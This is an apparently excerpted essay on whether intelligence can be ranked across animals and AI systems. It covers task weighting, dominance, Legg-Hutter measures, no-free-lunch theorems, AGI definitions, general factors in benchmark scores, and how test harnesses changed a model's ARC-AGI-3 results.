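Robert Deaner's G factor ranks groups of primates by how well they did on nine kinds of task. The ranking might have been different with other tasks, or with more weight on some of them. Anyone who calls one species more intelligent than another has to decide which tasks count and how much, and so does anyone who defines general intelligence as breadth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every such decision is arbitrary. This matters more if different decisions would change the ranking a lot.

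### An invented example

The scores below are invented, each out of 10. Task 4 could be memory for things seen only for an instant, assuming the chimpanzee wins it fairly.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7.75 |
| Chimpanzee | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Dog | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Parrot | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |

The averages give each task a quarter of the weight. Someone who thinks this is unfair to the chimpanzee can give task 4 more weight. Let w be the weight of task 4, and let the other three tasks share the rest equally.

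- The human scores 9 × (1 − w) + 4 × w.
- The chimpanzee scores 2.67 × (1 − w) + 6 × w, since 2.67 is its average on the first three tasks.
- The two are equal when w = 0.76.

The chimpanzee comes out ahead only if task 4 carries more than 76% of the weight and the other tasks share the rest equally. Task 4 still needs at least 75% if the rest is divided unequally. Few people would accept a measure of intelligence that gave three-quarters of its weight to memory for things seen briefly.

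The ranking of the dog and the parrot depends on how we weight the tasks. With equal weights, the dog leads 2.5 to 2.25. If we move 5 percentage points of weight from task 1 to task 2, the parrot leads 2.4 to 2.35. Nobody could justify 25% over 20% as the correct weight for task 1, so the question of which animal is more intelligent has no answer here, even though we know all their scores.

### Dominance and partial order

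One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The human dominates the dog and the parrot, so no choice of weights can put either of them ahead of the human. The human does not dominate the chimpanzee, because the chimpanzee does better on task 4.

Dominance gives a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs are ranked and others are not. For example, a university applicant with better grades than another in every subject ranks higher, but dominance does not rank an applicant with better grades in history against one with better grades in chemistry.

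Dominance alone is too strict to be very useful, because losing on a single task blocks it. We can rank more pairs by using the comparisons that hold for every reasonable set of weights. Suppose we agree only that each task should count for between 10% and 40%. Then the human ranks above the chimpanzee, and the chimpanzee ranks above both the dog and the parrot, whatever the exact weights. The dog and the parrot still can't be ranked against each other. The weight limits are also a judgement, but people who would never agree on exact weights might well agree on a range.

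Adding up scores also requires common units. If the tester marked task 4 out of 100 instead of 10, the human would get 40 for it and the chimpanzee 60, and the chimpanzee would win by 68 points to 67. Psychologists usually avoid this problem by measuring every score in standard deviations, but with two species they have to choose whose. A 2-point lead on task 4 would be enormous in human standard deviations if humans all scored between 3 and 5, but modest in chimpanzee ones if chimpanzees ranged from 1 to 10. Dominance doesn't require common units across tasks, because it depends only on who did better at each one. It does require measurement invariance, because if a task tests memory in one species and patience in another, we can't use it to compare their memories.

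### Is every single score arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone sorting all cognitive work into types of task, weighting the types, and combining the results into one number. The formula could even give a low total to anyone who is very bad at an important task. A system's intelligence might be 3.56 on "Model X", but there would always be a "Model Y" that was about as plausible and gave a very different result.

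The example supports their view that no single score is the true one, since the human scores 8.5 if task 4 has 10% of the weight and 6 if it has 60%. But the human is ahead of the chimpanzee with either weighting. The human also leads by 4 to 2 if we judge each by its worst task, and by 2,916 to 108 if we multiply the scores together. Two models can therefore give someone very different scores and still produce the same ranking.

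Their point about sorting tasks into types is harder to answer, because the example took its four tasks as given. Suppose a tester replaced task 4 with ten slightly different versions of it and weighted all 13 tasks equally. If the scores on each version matched those on the original task 4, the totals would again be 68 for the chimpanzee and 67 for the human. There is no agreed answer to questions like whether the ten versions test ten abilities or one. A tester can also leave out whole kinds of task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that we cannot detect electrical fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering, and a list with enough tasks like these would put us well behind some fish and birds.

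A list of tasks can be reasonable without being neutral. If we want to know which animals could learn to work in a kitchen, that purpose determines most of the list, and a dolphin's echolocation is irrelevant. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, since they say general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. People who define general intelligence as breadth can accept it too, as Chollet does when he insists that every measure must specify the range of tasks it covers. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether any range should be the standard.

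The weights also matter less when abilities are strongly correlated. If species ranked in the same order on every task, any weights would give that order. Deaner's groups of primates performed consistently enough across tasks to be fairly easy to rank. There is no comparable evidence for ranking a monkey against an octopus.

### Weights from mathematics

In Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. This still leaves room for personal judgement, because the length of that program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. On a machine with a built-in command for chess, a description of chess would be very short, so chess would get more weight.

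In the earlier example with three environments, the learner scored about 21 times as much as the chess program. Suppose we switch to a different reference machine, on which describing chess takes 1 bit, the levers 5 bits and alternation 6 bits. The chess program scores 1/2 × 1, or 0.5, while the learner scores 1/32 × 0.9 + 1/64 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.1, or about 0.09. By this measure, the chess program is now more than five times as intelligent as the learner, although neither has changed.

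Replacing one reference machine with another changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the program that lets one imitate the other. But a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that there is no useful limit on how much the choice of machine can change the scores. For any behaviour a computer could carry out, however stupid, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. They proved this by choosing a machine that puts most of the weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from that behaviour. Even AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, can score close to the minimum on a machine other than the one used to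 define it. Leike and Hutter therefore call these scores "entirely subjective".

Such machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter accept that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but say that natural choices make little difference to how simple agents rank. However, "natural" is hard to define. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring the machine to be easy to imitate on some standard machine, but concludes that someone must then choose the standard machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. This makes the choice of reference machine matter even more, because it determines which environments those are.

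Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any way an agent behaves, some possible environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else. The human in the table can dominate the dog only because the table lists a limited set of tasks.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Another way to avoid choosing weights would be to give every possible problem the same weight. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all methods of search would then come out equal. In their setting, a problem gives each of a finite number of points one of a finite number of values. A search algorithm checks one point at a time, can use what it has found to choose the next, and never checks the same point twice. The theorem states that:

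Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)

- f is a problem, and Σ means that the sum covers every possible problem.
- A and B are any two search algorithms.
- m is the number of points that each has checked.
- Φ is any measure of performance that depends only on the values found.
- E(Φ | f, m, A) is the performance to expect from algorithm A on problem f after m points.

Suppose three boxes stand in a row and each either contains a nut or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Two animals may each open two boxes, and both start with the left one. If animal A finds a nut there, it opens the middle box next; otherwise, it opens the right one. Animal B does the opposite.

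| Arrangements | Nuts found by A | Nuts found by B |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring boxes have nuts and the third is empty (2 arrangements) | 3 | 2 |
| All others (6 arrangements) | 5 | 6 |
| Total (8 arrangements) | 8 | 8 |

Animal A does better where nuts come in clumps and worse elsewhere. A similar theorem covers learning from data. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two scientists who test rival prediction methods on data they have held back. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the method that did worst. Their predictions are equally accurate when averaged over all possible worlds.

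The theorem therefore rules out a mind that is better than others at problems in general, if "in general" means averaged equally over every possible problem. No mind beats random search on that average, so weighting all problems equally can't provide a neutral ranking of minds, because they all get the same score.

But animals do not face every possible problem. In nearly all the problems the theorem counts, an animal could not use what it has found so far to predict what it will find next. A brain would waste energy in such a world. In our world animals can often make such predictions, because fruit grows in clumps, solid objects stay where they are, and yesterday's path to the river usually still leads there. Wolpert says he uses the equal average as a mathematical tool, not as a description of reality. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems that actually arise.

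Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all algorithms perform equally on a set of problems, for every measure of performance. The problems must be equally likely, and the set must be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any problem's values among the points gives a problem that is also in the set. The two clumped arrangements don't meet this condition, because shuffling the boxes can put the nuts at opposite ends. If we add that third arrangement, A and B find four nuts each and the advantage disappears. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problem people deal with in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

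Wolpert and Macready stress that structure in the world helps only an algorithm that reflects it, so a clever-looking method can still fail. Animal B, for example, would do worse in a clumped world than if it had opened boxes at random. Evolution and learning can fit a brain to its surroundings, however, and they may have fitted one species better than another to features of the world that both share. The theorem does not rule this out. The theorem also leaves out a real difference between animals, which is how well they remember where they have looked. It counts only new points, so an animal is not penalized for forgetting a place and searching it again. The zoo chimpanzees searching containers for food had to remember which ones they had already checked.

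Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to support their objection to definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. They also argue that a system with finite energy will do better by concentrating on a few tasks than by spreading its energy over many. This may often be true, but it does not follow from the theorem, under which specialists do no better than generalists on average over all problems. The advantage of concentrating is also smaller when learning one task helps with the others, as learning to read does.

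### Two replies to Kelly

Kelly argues that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. The computer scientist Ed Felten disagrees in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. He points out that playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is better than him at all of them, and so vastly better at the position. One mind could likewise be more intelligent than another by being better on every dimension.

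This is another case of dominance, and it refutes Kelly's inference. "Smarter" has a clear meaning when one side is ahead on every dimension, however many there are. A commenter on the post reasonably objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but understand intelligence less well. We have no equivalent of baseball's rules from which to list the skills that a mind needs.

Kelly could also reply that no single machine will ever dominate us by doing everything better than we do, as he predicts. He compares thinking with physical work. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average human at everything. He may be right, but a mind doesn't need to dominate us to be smarter. If a machine surpassed people at everything except judging whether milk had gone off, most of us would call it smarter. Felten himself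 expects machines to overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another, so the comparison may have no clear answer for a long time.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to Kelly's claim that every mind must make trade-offs, and to a similar argument by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. The essay attributes many of our limits to biology. A larger brain would use more energy, give off more heat and fit less easily through the birth canal. Smaller nerve cells would allow denser connections, but ours are already nearly small enough to fire at random. Evolution also selected people partly for getting on with their group, which can reward being likeable more than being right. A machine would not have to make these particular compromises, and might be able to switch between styles of thinking that interfere with each other in a human brain.

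The list is convincing as far as it goes, but some trade-offs have nothing to do with biology. In Gopnik's example, a machine that uses a pull on the unknown lever cannot use the same pull on the familiar one. The essay also takes the mostly positive correlations between human abilities as evidence against Hoel's idea that improving one ability usually harms another. But abilities can correlate positively even when there are trade-offs between them, as the comparison of rich and poor households showed.

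Even so, trade-offs are not enough to support Kelly's argument, because one mind may have more ability to divide among tasks than another. The human in the table has 31 points in total. A mind with 40 points could score 10 on every task and beat the human on all of them, even if each extra point on one task meant one point fewer on another. If the scale went above 10, a different specialist might outscore this mind on each task, but it would still beat the human.

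The essay's other proposal is to count only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the world. People can remove all the tardigrades from a square kilometre if they want to, and tardigrades cannot do the same to us, even though these tiny animals can survive almost anything and might outlast us in a catastrophe. The weights are no longer arbitrary because they serve a purpose, though according to the essay we don't know very well which skills would matter most. People have their power over the world as a civilisation, and no individual starting from scratch could have achieved much of it, so testing a student alone against a chimpanzee is a poor guide to how the two species would compare on this measure.

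## What the animal comparisons imply for defining and testing artificial intelligence

Anyone who tests an AI system, like anyone who compares a chimpanzee with a student, has to decide which abilities count, how to combine the scores, and how much practice and equipment to allow. People who define AGI mostly make the first two decisions by looking at what humans can do.

### Definitions built on the human profile

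*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model with adapted versions of the tests psychologists give people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI. Bodily skills don't count, and according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the list omits six physical or sensory abilities from a standard set of 16.

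The table gives their scores for two OpenAI models. The chimpanzee's scores are guesses.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
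| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 15 |

Ayumu's memory for numerals would come under visual working memory, which is worth 4 points and includes several other tasks. Scores are capped at full marks, so he would score no higher for beating every human than for matching a good one. The same cap applies to machines, so a system that was superhuman at five of the abilities and scored zero on the other five would get 50.

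Most of the tests depend on language, so they lack measurement invariance between apes and people, and a chimpanzee's total of 15 would not mean that it was about half as intelligent as GPT-4. The tests may also lack measurement invariance between people and machines, where the problem is harder to notice. A language model can answer a question because it has read a near-copy of it, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions. One strength can also hide a weakness. A model that can take in a whole book at once seems to have a good memory, but it may retain nothing in the next conversation.

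The total score can also hide such weaknesses. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system scoring 90% on speed gets 9 points toward its total even if it has no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say that a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole ability profile. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable.

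*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* replaces the ordinary average with a measure that penalises uneven scores. It combines a range of averages, including the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A system that scores 100% on five abilities and 25% on the other five has an ordinary average of 62.5% but a geometric mean of 50%. Under the combined measure, GPT-5 falls from 58% (slightly different from the total above) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

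The stricter averages can depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, so the calculation replaces GPT-5's zero on memory storage with a tiny positive number. This gives a geometric mean of 16%, but substituting 0.1% would give about 31%.

### Levels and percentiles

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that separate performance from breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a "competent" system as performing at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A narrow system reaches a level in one domain, and a general system does so on most tasks. On this scale, AlphaGo was a narrow virtuoso, while the chatbots of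 2024 were only "emerging" AGI, the level of an unskilled human.

These levels describe Ayumu better than a total score does. He might be a narrow virtuoso at recalling eight numerals. He would rank lower with five, because the levels compare him with skilled adults, not with students who have never practised. He would not reach any of the general levels. But the framework has nothing between narrow and general, an objection that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. They propose five degrees of generality. A chimpanzee that can find food, use tools and deal with rivals would be somewhere in the middle.

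DeepMind's later proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), does not combine results into a total score. It would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report, for each of ten faculties, the percentage of people that the system outperforms. Unlike Hendrycks's ten, these leave out speed, because it depends partly on hardware, and include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking). Both teams drew on human psychology but chose different lists, so taking humans as the standard does not by itself determine which abilities to count.

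Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness. By this standard, most people have at least one. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. GPT-5's profile is much more uneven than a typical person's, but human minds, which everyone calls general, are normally somewhat uneven too.

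### A definition based on learning

Goldfeder and colleagues want to stop using humans as the standard. They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, which would judge a system by how quickly it learns human tasks and other useful ones. Poor performance today would not count against a system that could quickly learn to do better. Ayumu would do badly by this measure, since he needed hundreds of sessions to learn nine numerals and could probably never learn to read.

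A language model is harder to score. GPT-5 got zero for storing new memories, so on its own it seems unable to learn much that lasts. But its engineers could train it on a new task, and the definition doesn't specify whether that would count as the system's own learning. If it does count, the model gets credit for the engineers' ability, which is Chollet's objection to judging programs by skill.

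Goldfeder and colleagues also support their proposal with examples of specialised systems, mainly AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They say that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. AlphaFold is an excellent specialist, but it cannot learn to fold laundry, so it would score close to zero for adaptability. They suggest combining specialists into larger systems, but such a system would be adaptable only if some part of it could produce a new specialist for a new task.

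They leave "useful" undefined and say the choice of definition hardly affects their argument, but it would affect the scores, because a tester still has to decide which tasks to include. Navigating by echoes, for example, is useful to a submarine crew but not to an accountant. The problem of arbitrary weights therefore remains, though only for tasks that humans cannot do.

### The claim that AGI is already here

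In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California, San Diego. They conclude that some artificial systems are now generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does, which they consider coherent but too far from most discussion of AI. They also accuse some sceptics of dogmatism for demanding a harder test after every success.

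Their conclusion is compatible with GPT-5's score of 57%. A system can be broad without matching an educated adult at everything, and GPT-5 scored at least 7 out of 10 on four of the ten abilities. The disagreement is mostly about how much breadth the word "general" requires. The charge of dogmatism is sometimes fair, but people can have good reasons to ask for a different test, as they did when narrow programs mastered chess.

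Goldfeder and colleagues think the term AGI has so many meanings that people can claim AGI has already arrived. They deny that language is enough for intelligence. They mention a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. This would be a good test of adaptability, but a person who could not move would also fail it, so a failure might show only that the machine lacked a suitable body.

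Another objection is that the comment compares only the outputs of people and language models, ignoring how each produces them. We got the idea of intelligence from human minds, which nobody designed, whereas engineers built language models to predict text. This difference matters if general intelligence means a mechanism like ours. If it means breadth of ability, a system's origins are irrelevant to whether it is intelligent, though knowing them helps us judge whether a test measures the same thing in people and models.

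Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that comparing AI with individuals is a mistake because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. This supports the earlier point that a lone student is a poor representative of human power over the world. The argument less clearly favours humans in a test, because a language model has learned from the writings of millions of people, while the student has to answer alone.

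### Whether AI systems have a common factor

Many leaderboards report AI systems' benchmark scores as if each benchmark measured a separate ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls this assumption naive, and other studies find that the scores are strongly correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, though up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a general factor, but two benchmarks that depend on knowledge were more closely related than that factor could explain.

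These shares are much larger than the roughly 40% typical of humans, partly because the models differ far more than people do. Suppose four small models each score 20 or 30 on two tests, with every combination occurring once, and four large models score 70 or 80 in the same way. Within each group, scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Yet across all eight models the correlation is 0.96, because the large models are better at both tests.

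The common factor in AI may therefore mostly reflect scale. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found that many capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computing used in training. This makes the factor more like G, which correlates with brain size in primates, than like g. A closer equivalent of g would come from testing hundreds of models of the same size and design that differed only in chance details, such as the order of their training data. If their scores on different tasks also correlated, differences in scale could not explain it.

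Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove part of this effect. He had scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component explained 90% of the variance. Later models were better on all five benchmarks, so he subtracted the score expected from each model's release date. The component still explained 77%. This is a useful check, but some of the effect of scale probably remains, because a company can release a large and a small model on the same day.

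Krakauer also warns that models are not independent individuals. They learn from much of the same text, and their developers work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks. Either could produce correlated scores without any shared ability to reason. In an earlier study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac also found a strong general factor, but concluded that it was better described as achievement than intelligence.

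The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less convincing. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024. He suggests that models had begun to specialise, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. With so few models, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance even if scores on the benchmarks were unrelated. The later models were also closer in ability, which by itself weakens correlations.

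He sees further evidence of specialisation in what remains of the scores after removing the general component. Seven of the ten correlations between these remainders were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But all five benchmarks had almost the same loading on the general component, so each model's five remainders had to add up to about zero, and a model above its general level on one benchmark had to be below it on others. This alone would make the average correlation about −0.25. The pattern within the ten is more interesting, because competition mathematics was still positively correlated with science, and school arithmetic with programming.

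### One number from many benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI makes use of these correlations in its Capabilities Index. It uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. For each model and benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

- Capability is a single number for the model, the same on every benchmark.
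- Difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%.
- Slope is how sharply scores rise with capability.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, a model with a capability of 1 should score 27%, and one with a capability of 3 should score 73%. This method can compare two models that took different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the two sets. Epoch then rescales the capabilities to give the published index.

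Unlike an average of percentages, the index doesn't penalize models that took only the hardest tests, but it assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. If we added a chimpanzee and a test of recalling numerals, the chimpanzee's failures elsewhere would give it a low capability score, and the formula would treat its success with numerals as error. The index is therefore a good summary only when models rank in roughly the same order across benchmarks, which a system with an unusual profile would not do.

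### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test on the same day. The test consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores more by using fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

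| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores that attracted attention, 62.7% and 99.9%, also came from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both cases, the difference is almost 36 points. With the provider's memory features, the effort setting hardly affected the score.

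An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared this with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. That was like comparing a trained Ayumu with untrained students. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over the older model.

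OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July how a harness can lower a model's score. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

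Neither harness is clearly fairer. The standard harness treats all models alike, which is useful for comparing them, but identical conditions can still favour one side, as when a fish and an elephant take the same test of tool use. For comparing models with people, the second harness seems fairer in one respect, since human players keep their thoughts between moves. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the harness. They admit this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

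Practice changed Ayumu, but Astra was the same model under both harnesses. Astra's training is more like Ayumu's practice than the harness is, and the test does not measure that training. With the provider's memory features, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize takes this as evidence of efficient learning, and within each game it is. But it does not show that Astra is more efficient than humans in Chollet's sense, because he would also count what each player knew beforehand.

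### Giving machines the animals' tests

Researchers can also test machines and people in the same experiment. Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 artificial agents in the Animal-AI Environment, the simulated world of the Animal-AI Olympics. The agents included the two best from that competition. Children and agents did about equally well at simple navigation. The children did much better when they had to take a detour, find a reward by ruling out other places, or remember an object that had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly at using tools.

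The children had spent years among solid objects, so practice was unequal here too, this time in favour of the humans. The agents are also far behind the AI systems of 2026, so we can infer little about those systems from the result. But the method is better than a contest on a single task. If the agents had also failed at simple navigation, the children might have led only because the agents could not control their movements. Since the agents could find their way, it is more likely that they lacked the other abilities.

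### Failures and victories

Failing one task does not show that a machine lacks broad ability, just as it does not for a person. How much a failure matters depends on how many other tasks need the missing ability. A system that sometimes mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle could still do most office work, but one that forgets every conversation will have trouble with any job that takes more than one conversation. Even a small weakness can be serious if it affects every step of a job. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job without an error only 36% of the time.

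Winning at one task does not prove broad ability. The win is better evidence if the task is new to the winner, and better still if the winner also does well at unrelated tasks. Astra succeeded at many unfamiliar games, which is much stronger evidence than a victory at chess. But ARC Prize points out that the games all have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems in the world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

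Burnell and colleagues therefore want several tasks for each faculty, in different formats, kept private until the test and checked by an independent group. In March 2026 they found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so nobody could use their method at that time to draw a complete ability profile of any AI system.
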